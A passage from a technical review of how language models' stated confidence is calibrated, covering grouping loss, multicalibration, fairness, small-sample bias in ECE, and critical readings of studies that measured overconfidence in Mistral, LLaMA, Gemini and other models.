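A correction based only on the confidence number cannot turn the top row into the bottom one, because it would have to change the same 0.9 into two different values. It needs other information about the question, such as how famous the person is. Kull and Flach's example has the same structure. Their model scores eight cases by one feature, but the outcome depends on another, so the model gives 0.9 both to cases that are certain to be positive and to cases with a 50% chance of being positive.

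(Kull and Flach add up the squared errors for both possible outcomes, as do several later papers. This doubles every figure, so the Brier score of 0.25 in the example would be 0.50 under their convention.)

The true chance $q$ that a language model's answer is right can be defined in several ways. Once a model has written that Einstein was born in January, the answer is wrong. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* that the "probability" that a fixed answer is right may be just 0 or 1. Under that definition, the example has no irreducible loss, and its grouping loss at 90% confidence is 0.21 instead of 0.04. A researcher can instead define $q$ as the share of right answers when the model answers the same question many times, or as the accuracy for a specified type of question, as the example does. The calibration loss is 0.04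 under all three definitions, but the boundary between grouping loss and irreducible loss depends on what information about the question and answer is used to define $q$.

### A lower bound that depends on the groups

A researcher can estimate calibration loss from confidences and outcomes alone, but grouping loss depends on $q$, which is usually unknown. A single answer reveals only whether it was right or wrong. The accuracy of a whole group of answers is easier to estimate, and Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond Calibration*, used this to split the grouping loss once more. Sort the questions into groups that do not overlap, and let $a_g$ be the accuracy within a question's group at a given confidence. Then

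$$\text{grouping loss} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(a - a_g)^2]}_{\text{spread between groups}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(a_g - q)^2]}_{\text{spread within groups}}$$

The spread within groups is unknown, but it cannot be negative. The spread between groups is therefore a lower bound on the grouping loss.

A low bound may only mean that the researcher chose uninformative groups. Sorting the example's questions by fame gives a bound of 0.04. Suppose half of the famous people are actors, about whom the model is always right, and half are scientists, about whom it is right 80% of the time. Sorting into actors, scientists and obscure people would then raise the bound to 0.045. Sorting by the first letter of the surname would probably give groups with about equal accuracy and a bound near zero, although the model's errors would be the same.

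Perez-Lebel and colleagues used decision trees to find informative groups. A decision tree sorts cases by yes-or-no tests on their features, and each final branch, or leaf, is a group. They put the predictions into bins by confidence, then fitted a tree within each bin to separate right predictions from wrong ones. A tree can pick up accidental patterns, so they fitted it on one part of the data and measured the accuracy of each leaf on the other part. In their tests on real models, the features were the activations of the second-to-last layer, so a leaf may not match any category a person would name. Chen and colleagues later used the same method to estimate the grouping losses of Mistral and LLaMA.

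Even on the held-out data, chance differences between leaves can look like grouping loss. If every leaf has 30 answers and a true accuracy of 70%, the measured accuracies will still have a variance of $0.7 \times 0.3 / 30 = 0.007$, nearly a fifth of the grouping loss in the example. Perez-Lebel and colleagues therefore subtract an estimate of this noise. If leaf $j$ contains $n_j$ of the $n$ answers in a bin, $\hat{a}_j$ is the share of right answers in the leaf and $\hat{a}$ is the share in the whole bin, the estimate for that bin is

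$$\sum_j \frac{n_j}{n}(\hat{a}_j - \hat{a})^2 - \left(\sum_j \frac{n_j}{n}\,\frac{\hat{a}_j(1-\hat{a}_j)}{n_j - 1} - \frac{\hat{a}(1-\hat{a})}{n-1}\right)$$

The sum before the large bracket is the raw spread between leaves, and the bracket estimates how much of it is due to chance. They also subtract a term for the binning itself, since a bin combines answers with slightly different confidences, whose accuracies may differ for that reason alone. In simulations where they knew the true grouping loss, the corrected estimate came close to it when the groups were fine enough, while the raw estimate was much too high. (The corrected figure can still exceed the true loss through sampling error.)

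They then tested 15 image classifiers on pictures of objects in unusual forms, such as origami and tattoos. Most had substantial grouping loss, and recalibrating them did not remove it. One network was still strongly overconfident in one part of the data and underconfident in the other after recalibration. They found little or no grouping loss on ordinary photographs. Similarly, a language model that classified questions by topic had grouping loss on five topics that were new to it but showed no sign of any on the five topics from its training. This suggests that grouping loss is larger when questions differ from the training data. However, these estimates are lower bounds, so a value near zero on familiar material does not prove that the model has no grouping loss there.

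### Calibration within groups and multicalibration

A researcher who knows in advance which groups matter can check calibration in each of them. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) defines calibration within groups for scores that estimate the chance of an outcome. Among the people in each group who get a given score, the share with the outcome must match that score. For factual questions, this means that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, both for questions about obscure people and for questions about famous people. This condition is stronger than an overconfidence gap of zero in each group, because errors at different confidence levels can cancel within a group, as they can overall.

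Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, extended the idea to large collections of groups that may overlap, and called it multicalibration. A confidence score is multicalibrated for a collection $\mathcal{G}$, up to a tolerance $\alpha$, if

$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[\,y - c \mid c = v,\ \text{the question is in } g\,]\,\bigr| \le \alpha$$

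for every confidence value $v$ and every group $g$ in $\mathcal{G}$. (The formal definition makes an exception for a small part of each group, where a confidence value is too rare to check.)

A model can be calibrated on broad categories of questions but not on their combinations. Suppose a model gives 70% confidence to equal numbers of questions about European people, Asian people, European companies and Asian companies. It is right 90% of the time about European people and Asian companies, and 50% of the time about Asian people and European companies. Its accuracy is then 70% for people, for companies, for Europe and for Asia. The model is perfectly calibrated for each category, but its confidence is off by 20 points for every combination.

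A model can't reasonably be expected to be calibrated on every possible group, because one such group is the set of all its wrong answers. Calibration on that group would require zero confidence in each answer, so the model would have to identify exactly which of its answers were wrong. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore consider only fairly large groups that a simple computation can identify from the available information, for example by combining four attributes or using a small decision tree.

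If a score is perfectly multicalibrated for a set of groups that do not overlap, every group has the same accuracy at any given confidence, so the lower bound on grouping loss from those groups is zero. There may still be grouping loss between other groups. *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2024) measures how far a model falls short of multicalibration by comparing confidence with accuracy separately in each group and averaging the absolute differences. When the model in the running example gives 70% confidence to every answer, this error is 20 points, although the ordinary ECE is zero. Several algorithms find groups with such errors or correct the confidence within them.

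### Grouping loss and fairness

Interest in calibration within groups comes partly from debates over scores that estimate something about a person. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if a score of 0.7 meant a 90% chance for one group and a 50% chance for another, decision-makers would have an incentive to treat people with the same score differently depending on their group. They discuss COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to be arrested again. Critics found that it wrongly labelled black defendants as higher-risk more often than white defendants, while its defenders replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups.

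Kleinberg and colleagues proved that these demands usually conflict. If a score is calibrated within each of two groups, its average for positive cases and its average for negative cases cannot both be equal across the groups, unless prediction is perfect or the outcome is equally common in both. Factual questions can create the same conflict. In the running example, a model with 90% confidence in its answers about famous people and 50% in its answers about obscure people is calibrated in both groups, but its right answers about obscure people get less confidence than its right answers about famous people. Raising confidence in the right answers about obscure people would also raise it in the wrong ones, because the model cannot distinguish them. The calibrated figures are more useful to a reader deciding which answers to check.

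Even calibration within groups does not guarantee fair treatment. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe a lender that gives every member of a disadvantaged community the same low probability of repaying a loan. If that probability equals the community's average repayment rate, the score is calibrated for the community, but it harms the members who are likely to repay. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) also concludes that calibration is not enough to make scores accurate or decisions equitable.

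A high grouping loss does not by itself show that a model harms a demographic group. The loss may come from differences between easy and hard questions, or between old and recent events. The harm also depends on how people use the answers. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) showed that the same grouping loss can lead to better or worse decisions depending on the threshold. If every answer in the running example carries 70% confidence, a reader who accepts any answer with at least a 40% chance of being right would accept all of them, even if they knew the true chances, so the grouping loss doesn't affect their decisions. An editor who requires a 60% chance would accept the answers about obscure people, although those answers have only a 50% chance of being right.

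A low grouping loss can also hide a serious error in a small group. Suppose questions about obscure people made up 1% of the total instead of half. If the model gave every question the same confidence, it would be calibrated overall at 89.6%. It would then be overconfident by almost 40 points on the questions about obscure people, but the grouping loss would be less than 0.002.

### Why small groups look worse by chance

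An obvious way to compare groups is to compute the ECE for each. However, the ECE is biased upwards, and the bias is larger in small groups. Even if a model is perfectly calibrated, the measured accuracy in a bin will be a little above or below the confidence by chance. These errors have no consistent direction, but the ECE counts them all as positive. Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, call this "folding". If the measured error is normally distributed around a true error $e$ with standard error $\sigma$, its average absolute value is

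$$\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;e^{*} + e\,\bigl[2\Phi(e/\sigma) - 1\bigr], \qquad e^{*} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{e^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With no true error, this equals about $0.8\sigma$. When the true error is several times larger than $\sigma$, the bias almost disappears. The best-calibrated models therefore suffer most from it, as *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) also found in simulations.

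For example, a perfectly calibrated model might give equal numbers of answers at 5%, 15% and so on up to 95% confidence, with each level in its own bin. Its measured ECE would be about 0.01 on average with 10,000 answers and about 0.10 with 100. So a researcher with 10,000 questions about Americans and 100 about Indians could expect to measure about ten times as much calibration error for Indians, even if the model were perfectly calibrated for both.

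Sadatsafavi and colleagues measured the effect of sample size with a model that predicts deaths after heart attacks. They applied it to random samples of different sizes from a pool of 32,000 patients. Using a smoothed measure related to the ECE, they found an average error of 13.0 per thousand in samples of 500 and 4.4 in the full pool. A perfectly calibrated model would have scored 12.0 in samples of 500, so the small-sample result was almost indistinguishable from noise. Their strongest correction lowered the 13.0 to 6.7, still well above the corrected 3.9 for the full pool.

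Another correction is to use fewer bins, which reduces the noise but may let opposite errors cancel within a bin. *V-ECE* (2026) proposes fitting the calibration curve on some of the data and testing it on the rest. A poorly fitted curve can then only lower the estimate, so a small group might look better calibrated than it is. Comparing models on the same questions does not solve the problem either, because the size of the overestimate can differ between models, as *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) warns.

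The same problem makes some published differences between groups hard to interpret. Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma (2026), in *The Confidence Trap*, tested which pronoun language models prefer in sentences about people's occupations, and compared the results with human judgements of gender bias. They computed ECE separately for cases where a model preferred the male pronoun and cases where it preferred the female one. On a set of 720 sentences, Falcon3-7B's ECE was 0.079 for the male pronoun and 0.273 for the female one. The difference may be real, but the model's choices determine the size of each group, so if it seldom chose the female pronoun, the higher figure would be based on few sentences. ECE also doesn't show whether the model was overconfident or underconfident in either group.

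A comparison of groups should report each group's signed overconfidence gap, the number of answers, and a 95% interval to show how precise the estimated gap is. Unlike the ECE, the signed gap has no upward bias, because chance errors in opposite directions cancel on average. In the running example, the model is overconfident by 20 points about obscure people once every confidence is 70%. With 1,000 answers, the interval would run from about 17 to 23 points, and with 50 answers from about 6 to 34. With 20 answers, it would run from about −2 to 42, so the data would be compatible with no overconfidence.

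Reporting confidence and accuracy alongside the gap also helps explain it. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) reports all three for a conventional classifier, with groups defined by ethnicity and education. The gap ranged from 1.7 points for people in the "Asian/Other" category with some college education to 11.6 points for Hispanic college graduates. Across nine of the groups, average confidence stayed between 56% and 58% while accuracy ranged from 48% to 55%, so most of the variation in their gaps came from accuracy.

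Overconfidence and underconfidence within a group can cancel out in the signed gap, so researchers should also report a calibration curve or a bias-corrected ECE for large groups. To claim that two groups' gaps differ, a researcher needs an interval for the difference between them. If the groups are independent, this interval is wider than the interval for either gap alone.

Testing many groups and reporting only the worst creates a further bias. Suppose a researcher tests 50 groups of 50 answers each, and the model's confidence and true accuracy are both 70% in every group. The worst group will still appear overconfident by about 15 percentage points on average. The researcher can check whether such a gap is real by testing the model on new questions from that group.

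## Mistral and LLaMA tested on facts about people, companies and songs

Perez-Lebel and colleagues measured grouping loss only in classifiers, which pick a label for an image or a text. Chen and colleagues appear to have been the first to measure it in models that write their own answers. They tested two chat-tuned models with 7 billion parameters each, Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1. The models had to be open because the second half of the study uses their internal representations of the questions to correct their confidence. The study did not test base models, so it cannot show how much of the two models' overconfidence came from chat tuning.

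### Thirty thousand questions from a knowledge base

The questions come from YAGO, a public knowledge base that stores facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Albert Einstein, birth date, 1879-03-14). Chen and colleagues collected about 10,000 triples for each of three relations: a person's birth date, a company's founder and a song's composer. They chose relations with few correct answers per subject, so that YAGO probably lists them all. A fixed template turned each triple into a question, such as "Who founded the business Microsoft?" For birth dates, only the year had to be right, so the reply that put Einstein's birth on 14 January 1879 would have passed.

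They kept half the questions for the final measurements, about 5,000 per relation, and used the rest to fit the decision trees and the corrections.

A knowledge base holds information about each subject that an ordinary quiz lacks. Chen and colleagues measured each subject's popularity by counting its backlinks, the Wikipedia pages that link to its page, and also recorded nationality and gender for people. This let them group the same answers by several features without asking more questions.

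They used stated confidence and SelfCheckGPT, the consistency-based method in which a second model compares repeated replies with the original one. That second model produces a score for "entailment" ($z_e$), one for "contradiction" ($z_c$) and one for "neutral". Chen and colleagues ignored the neutral score and computed

$$P(\text{contradict}) = \frac{e^{z_c}}{e^{z_e} + e^{z_c}}$$

A repeated reply that neither supports nor contradicts the original therefore still counts as partly supporting or partly contradicting it, depending on which of the two remaining scores is higher.

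Another model of the same type judged each answer by deciding whether the fact from YAGO, written as a sentence, entailed the answer. This meant "William Henry Gates III" could count as "Bill Gates". When a song had two composers, naming either one was enough. Chen and colleagues checked 50 of these judgements by hand and agreed with all of them.

Finding no errors in 50 checks is reassuring, but the judge's error rate could still be about 6%. Mistral got only 6% or 7% of the birth years right, so that figure would change a lot if the judge accepted even a few wrong answers in every hundred. At the accuracies in this study, a random sample of 50 would also contain only around ten right answers, too few to show how often the judge rejects a correct one.

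### The main results and their unusual scale

The table gives the losses before any correction, multiplied by 100 as in the paper. The accuracies come from an appendix to an early version of the paper. The last column converts the calibration loss into a typical gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model and confidence method | Relation | Accuracy | Brier score | Calibration loss | Grouping loss | Typical distance |
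|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, stated | Birth date | 14.6% | 84.38 | 60.40 | 1.61 | 55 |
| LLaMA-7B, stated | Founder | 18.0% | 105.55 | 79.34 | 0.88 | 63 |
| LLaMA-7B, stated | Composer | 35.8% | 86.78 | 56.83 | 2.10 | 53 |
| Mistral-7B, stated | Birth date | 6.2% | 150.18 | 139.02 | 0.38 | 83 |
| Mistral-7B, stated | Founder | 14.1% | 160.62 | 143.70 | 0.82 | 85 |
| Mistral-7B, stated | Composer | 28.3% | 128.47 | 94.66 | 9.55 | 69 |
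| LLaMA-7B, SelfCheckGPT | Birth date | 15.9% | 54.08 | 33.56 | 0.28 | 41 |
| LLaMA-7B, SelfCheckGPT | Founder | 19.9% | 49.99 | 26.47 | 0.55 | 36 |
| LLaMA-7B, SelfCheckGPT | Composer | 36.1% | 58.67 | 25.56 | 4.67 | 36 |
| Mistral-7B, SelfCheckGPT | Birth date | 7.2% | 11.43 | 1.34 | 0.21 | 8 |
| Mistral-7B, SelfCheckGPT | Founder | 9.4% | 21.72 | 9.65 | 0.03 | 22 |
| Mistral-7B, SelfCheckGPT | Composer | 25.3% | 24.17 | 3.84 | 0.95 | 14 |

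Four of the Brier scores are above 100 because Chen and colleagues took their estimator from Perez-Lebel and colleagues, who, like Kull and Flach, add up the squared errors for both outcomes. The squared difference between a confidence and an outcome of 0 or 1 is at most 1, or 100 on this scale, so the worst possible score is 200. Every loss in the table is twice what the one-outcome formula would give.

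The worst possible score is then 200, and every loss in the table is twice what the one-outcome formula would give.

The accuracies provide a check on this reading. Subtracting the calibration loss from the Brier score leaves the error that would remain if each confidence equaled the accuracy at that level. This remainder cannot be larger than the error from using the model's overall accuracy $a$ as the confidence for every answer, which is $a(1-a)$ for one outcome and $2a(1-a)$ for two. For Mistral's stated confidence on birth dates, the remainder is 11.16. With an accuracy of 6.2%, the maximum is 5.8 for one outcome and 11.6 for two, so only the doubled scale is possible. The same is true of the other eleven rows.

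The typical distance in the last column is the square root of half the calibration loss. For Mistral's stated confidence on birth dates, that is $\sqrt{1.3902/2} \approx 0.83$, or 83 points. Mistral got so few answers right that nearly all of this distance must be overconfidence. A constant stated confidence of about 89% would give almost exactly the same Brier score and calibration loss.

### The more overconfident model depends on the method

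On birth dates, Mistral's calibration loss is 139.02 with stated confidence, a typical distance of 83 points, and 1.34 with SelfCheckGPT, a typical distance of 8 points. Mistral looks worse than LLaMA on all three relations with stated confidence, but better on all three when the confidence comes from repeated replies.

Mistral may have contradicted itself more often when it did not know an answer, while LLaMA repeated its mistakes. LLaMA's replies may also have differed in ways the comparison model failed to classify as contradictions. The two methods use different prompts, so they don't score exactly the same answers. Mistral named the right founder 14.1% of the time when asked to state its confidence as well, but only 9.4% of the time under SelfCheckGPT.

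Giving every answer a confidence of 50% would produce a Brier score of 50 on the doubled scale. Stated confidence did worse than that in all six rows, and LLaMA's SelfCheckGPT scores were close to it. A more demanding baseline uses the model's overall accuracy as the confidence for every answer. Mistral with SelfCheckGPT, the best combination in the study, did clearly better than this baseline on composers (24 against 38) and slightly better on birth dates (11 against 13), but worse on founders (22 against 17).

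The impressive figure of 1.34 was partly easy to achieve, because Mistral rarely knew the birth year and its repeated guesses rarely agreed, so low confidence was nearly always justified. When Chen and colleagues pooled the three relations, Mistral was still overconfident under SelfCheckGPT. Answers with a confidence of about 0.50 were right only about 20% of the time. The curve for birth dates alone lay close to the diagonal, so founders and composers must account for most of the overconfidence.

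The larger models were not better calibrated. Chen and colleagues also ran SelfCheckGPT on LLaMA-13B, whose calibration loss was about the same as the 7B model's on birth dates (33.93) and higher on founders (40.71) and composers (32.83). Mixtral-8x7B, a larger model from Mistral AI, had losses of 27.40 on founders and 23.74 on composers, several times those of Mistral-7B. Mixtral refused to give birth dates on privacy grounds, so the study could not check its nationality results, which come from the birth-date questions, on that model.

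LLaMA-13B was also overconfident on questions that were not made from templates. It answered questions from four existing sets, again with SelfCheckGPT, and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the answers. Its calibration loss was 17.91 on the trivia questions of TriviaQA, 52.53 on school science, 61.07 on the misconceptions in TruthfulQA and 70.21 on medical flashcards, which correspond to typical distances of 30 to 59 points.

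### Fame, nationality and gender

To study fame, Chen and colleagues sorted the answers by confidence into 15 bins of equal size and divided each bin into eight groups by the number of backlinks. Within a bin, answers about popular subjects tended to be right more often than average, and answers about obscure subjects less often. The models were therefore more overconfident about obscure subjects.

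Each of these groups would contain about 120 answers. At a true accuracy of 20%, chance would typically move the measured accuracy by 3 to 4 percentage points, so large differences between groups are probably real. Pooling the relations is another problem because songs, companies and people may differ in both their number of backlinks and the difficulty of their questions. Still, the finding about fame is the best supported of the study's group findings. The pattern also appeared when Chen and colleagues looked only at Mistral's birth dates, and again in a separate test on the countries where films were made.

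For nationality, they compared people from the United States, Germany, France, India and China. Mistral's confidence in birth dates, measured with SelfCheckGPT, was reasonably calibrated for Americans and French people, but they write that it "performs dismally" for nearly all Indian and Chinese people. Both models also got fewer of the Indian and Chinese birth dates right. LLaMA was overconfident about all five nationalities, so its confidence did not divide as clearly between them.

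On additional questions about where people were born, Mistral's calibration curve was better for men than for women. This result covers only one model, one relation and one confidence method, so it is weak evidence for a general difference. The men and women in the sample may also differ in fame, profession or the period in which they lived.

The paper presents the nationality and gender results as curves, without giving each group's overconfidence gap or any intervals. This omission matters more for nationality than for fame, because the nationality groups are not equal eighths of the data. If a point on the Indian curve represented 20 answers with a true accuracy of 20%, its measured accuracy would typically be off by 9 percentage points. Random errors of that size could easily make a curve look jagged, but they would be unlikely to push every point in the same direction.

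### A dramatic curve and a small loss

The nationality curves are hard to reconcile with the grouping loss for the same answers. Mistral's birth dates under SelfCheckGPT have a measured grouping loss of 0.21. Halving it and taking the square root, as before, gives a typical spread in accuracy of only 3 points between groups of answers with the same confidence. From that spread alone, a reader would not suspect that the confidence is unreliable for Indian and Chinese people.

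Part of the answer may be that the groups are small. A loss of 0.21 would result if 1% of the answers were about 33 points less accurate than the rest at the same confidence. Most of Mistral's birth-date answers had low confidence and were wrong, whatever the person's nationality. A calibration curve can give a handful of confident answers as much space as thousands of unconfident ones, while the grouping loss weights them by number. The measured loss is also only a lower bound, and the decision trees that formed the groups sorted questions by the model's internal representation of them, not by nationality.

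The grouping loss is less than 4% of the calibration loss in eight of the table's twelve rows, and never more than a quarter, although Chen and colleagues call it "significant". For most of these combinations of model, method and relation, confidence was too high almost everywhere, which was a much bigger problem than the differences between groups.

Songs are the exception. Mistral's grouping loss on composers was 9.55 with stated confidence, a typical spread of 22 points, and LLaMA's was 4.67 with SelfCheckGPT, a spread of 15 points. In both cases, a single correction for all answers would leave sizeable errors. It is unclear which kinds of song were responsible, because groups found in a model's internal representations are unlabelled.

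These estimates also seem rather unstable. LLaMA-13B's grouping loss on composers before correction is 1.34 in the main comparison but 3.05 in a separate test of how many groups to use, which apparently used the same model, relation and confidence method. On the four existing question sets, the estimates were 5.19 for school science, 1.17 for TruthfulQA and exactly zero for TriviaQA and the medical flashcards. Those sets had at most 1,000 questions each, so the zeros may only mean that the estimator had too little data to detect grouping loss.

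### Other explanations for the nationality gap

Chen and colleagues did not compare Indians and Americans of equal fame. Suppose that when a model is 60% confident, it is right about 60% of famous people and 20% of obscure people, whatever their nationality. If three quarters of the Americans in the sample are famous but only a quarter of the Indians are, the model will be right about 50% of the Americans and 30% of the Indians. It would look overconfident by 10 points about Americans and by 30 points about Indians, even though nationality itself had no effect.

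The questions could also be harder for reasons other than fame. They identified each subject only by name, and many people share some Chinese and Indian names, especially when the names are written in the Latin alphabet. A model might then give the correct birth year of a different person. Errors or gaps in YAGO would also count against the model, and these are probably more common for subjects that few editors have worked on. Both problems would appear in the results as overconfidence.

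A later dataset shows how researchers could separate fame from origin. Iferroudjene, Poggel and colleagues (2026), in *A Wikidata-Based Framework to Measure Cross-Lingual Bias in Multilingual Large Language Models*, selected people associated with nine languages from Wikidata, a knowledge base related to Wikipedia. They began with 6,075 people linked to English who had complete records, but only 275 linked to Hindi and 267 to Chinese. To balance the groups, they sorted people into narrow bands by how many Wikipedia language editions and related sites had a page on them. They then took the same number of people for each language from each band, which left 231 per language.

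They then asked twelve open models about these people's birth dates, birthplaces, occupations and citizenship. The models included Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which are later versions of the two that Chen and colleagues tested. With fame balanced, accuracy varied mainly with the language of the question. Asking in the language associated with the person did not consistently give the best results.

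This makes it more plausible that fame explains part of the gap in the 2024 study, but does not prove it. Iferroudjene and colleagues measured accuracy and not confidence, and grouped people by language instead of nationality. They also included only people with at least nine of these pages, which excludes the obscure people about whom Mistral and LLaMA were most overconfident. A direct test would apply the same matching to the YAGO questions and compare the models' overconfidence about Indians and Americans within each band.

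Until someone does that, the stronger claims in the paper go beyond its evidence. In the conclusion, Chen and colleagues write of "consistent discrimination" towards minority groups, and in the conference abstract they describe their correction as reducing biases against such groups. They are more careful in the abstract of the October 2024 version, where they say only that overconfidence varies between answers, for example with the nationality of the person in question. That narrower description fits the curves for Mistral. To predict where else the error will occur, a developer would need to know whether fame or nationality causes it.

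### A later audit with newer models

Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, tested newer models on 7,731 facts from the knowledge base Wikidata. This was about a quarter as many facts as in the YAGO study, but they covered 60 relations instead of three.

The models did not write answers. For each fact, Kissling and colleagues built one statement per candidate answer, such as "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan" and "Balach Marri died in Iran", and computed the probability of each statement. They rescaled these probabilities to sum to 1 and took the candidate with the largest share as the model's answer. They then turned the shares into a confidence in several ways:

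- The simplest is the share of the top candidate.
- The margin is that share minus the runner-up's, so shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give 0.3.
- The paraphrase average uses five wordings of the statement. It adds up the top shares from the wordings that favour the chosen answer and divides by five, so disagreement lowers it.
- The entropy score is 1 minus the entropy of the different answers that the five wordings produce. It ignores how many wordings favoured each answer.

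The table shows the calibration error for some of the chat-tuned models. This error is like the ECE, except that each bin holds the same number of answers.

| Chat-tuned model | Top share | Margin | Paraphrase average | Entropy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.170 | 0.072 | 0.036 | 0.288 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.086 | 0.040 | 0.048 | 0.433 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.247 | 0.118 | 0.083 | 0.162 |
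| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.114 | 0.047 | 0.034 | 0.371 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.193 | 0.117 | 0.053 | 0.436 |

Kissling and colleagues found that most models were overconfident, markedly so when the top share was used as the measure of confidence. As with Mistral's birth dates, the result depends heavily on the method, and the error for Llama-3.1-8B ranges from 0.04 to 0.43 on the same facts. The high entropy figures do not necessarily mean overconfidence. If four wordings favour one answer and the fifth favours another with a similar share, the entropy score falls to about 0.31, which may well be too low.

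Within each family, the larger models had smaller errors when confidence was measured as the top share, unlike LLaMA-13B and Mixtral in the YAGO study. But the tasks are too different to compare directly, because choosing from a list is easier than producing a name or a year. Kissling and colleagues also found that calibration improved when they offered more candidates.

Their audit supports the general finding of overconfidence about facts, but not the findings about groups. It does not compare nationalities or genders, and it provides little evidence about obscure people because its facts come from a collection designed to avoid rare Wikidata entries.

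Neither study covers the strongest current models. LLaMA-7B and Mistral-7B date from 2023 and got between 6% and 36% of the YAGO questions right, which left a lot of room for overconfidence. More accurate models have less room for it and may also fail for different reasons. Calderon and Yona (2026), in *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, found that frontier models have stored nearly all the facts in their tests but often fail to recall them. The size of the errors in the 2024 study is therefore a poor guide to current models, and new measurements are needed to find out whether the differences by fame and nationality persist.

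## Overconfidence by difficulty, topic and fame

A model that reports about the same confidence for every question will be most overconfident on the questions it answers least accurately. In the running example, the model gave every answer 90% confidence. It was right about famous people 90% of the time but about obscure people only 50% of the time, so its confidence for them was 40 points too high.

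Real models may adjust their confidence somewhat. If average confidence on a set of questions follows accuracy $a$ along a straight line, $\alpha + \beta a$, then

$$\text{gap} = \alpha - (1-\beta)\,a$$

With $\beta = 0$, confidence is flat, so every point of lost accuracy adds a full point to the gap. With $\beta = 1$, the gap is the same on easy and hard questions. For values in between, the gap grows more slowly as accuracy falls, and the model becomes underconfident once its accuracy exceeds $\alpha/(1-\beta)$. Flat confidence can therefore make the gap differ between subjects even if nothing about the subjects affects confidence. The size of these differences depends on $\beta$, which varies a lot between models.

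### Confidence that barely moves

Two Gemini models reported the same average confidence on an easier test and a harder one. In *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, Ghosh and Panday (2026) asked four models for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, using 1,500 questions from each of four tests. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reported an average confidence of 99.5% on both ARC, a multiple-choice test of school science, and TriviaQA, which gives no answer options. It got 88.3% right on ARC but only 57.2% on TriviaQA, so the gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 11 points to 42. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported 99.9% on both tests, with gaps of 8 and 40 points. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 lowered its confidence from 93.7% on ARC to 88.2% on TriviaQA, while its accuracy fell from 92.6% to 45.9%.

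Some of the study's other figures are doubtful. Ghosh and Panday credit Haiku with adjusting its confidence to the question, because its scores had a standard deviation of 41 points around a mean of 86. On a scale from 0 to 100, the standard deviation cannot exceed 35 points at that mean, so the data must include some misread or out-of-range scores. (Gemini 2.5 Pro's standard deviation is also impossibly large.)

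Their main conclusion, that less capable models are more overconfident, depends heavily on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, which was right 23.3% of the time with an average confidence of 95.7%. But Kimi K2 got only 6.6% on HellaSwag, where guessing among four options would give about 25%, so a fault in reading or grading its answers seems more likely than ignorance. Among the other three models, Haiku was less accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro but better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.122 against 0.185.

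SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, offers a better test because the same questions can be made easier. In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) asked six chat models these questions, first without answer options and then with the right answer and three plausible wrong ones. The paper reports expected calibration error (ECE) rather than average confidence. The gap between average confidence and accuracy cannot exceed the ECE, so average confidence is at most accuracy plus ECE.

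| Model | Accuracy, no options | ECE, no options | Highest possible confidence | Accuracy, with options | ECE, with options | Highest possible confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% | 0.450 | 80% | 73% | 0.037 | 77% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 20% | 0.612 | 82% | 65% | 0.165 | 82% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 0.750 | 83% | 47% | 0.320 | 79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6% | 0.799 | 85% | 45% | 0.367 | 81% |
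| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 0.810 | 86% | 44% | 0.361 | 80% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5% | 0.799 | 85% | 46% | 0.367 | 82% |

Average confidence was about 80% to 86% without answer options and 77% to 82% with them, assuming that nearly all of the calibration error (ECE) is overconfidence, which is almost inevitable at accuracies of 5% or 8%. These estimates may be a few points off, because the models declined to answer between 6% and 33% of the questions when given no options, and the ECE may leave those out. Chhikara concludes that answer options improve calibration. The ECE did fall sharply with options, but mostly because accuracy rose closer to confidence, which hardly changed.

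Confidence that barely varies may also explain the differences by topic. Without answer options, the ECE averaged 0.72 for answers that were dates, numbers or people, and 0.64 for places. GPT-4o's ECE varied more, from 0.35 for places and 0.41 for dates to 0.51 for people and 0.53 for numbers. The models were relatively accurate about places, which would lower the ECE even if their confidence was the same for every type of answer. With options, the average ECE fell most for people, to 0.22, and only to 0.32 for places. Chhikara suggests that the options helped the models distinguish people with similar names. The breakdown has no confidence intervals, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

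### Hard tests and easy tests

Confidence does respond to difficulty in other experiments, but usually too little. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models in a preregistered study, committing to their main analyses in advance. On average, the models were overconfident by 9 points, but they were underconfident on the two easiest tests. The table shows averages over the eleven models.

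| Test | Task | Accuracy | Confidence | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Multiple-choice science | 96% | 91% | −5 |
| SAT-EN | Questions about a passage | 94% | 82% | −12 |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 82% | 92% | +10 |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles | 59% | 84% | +25 |
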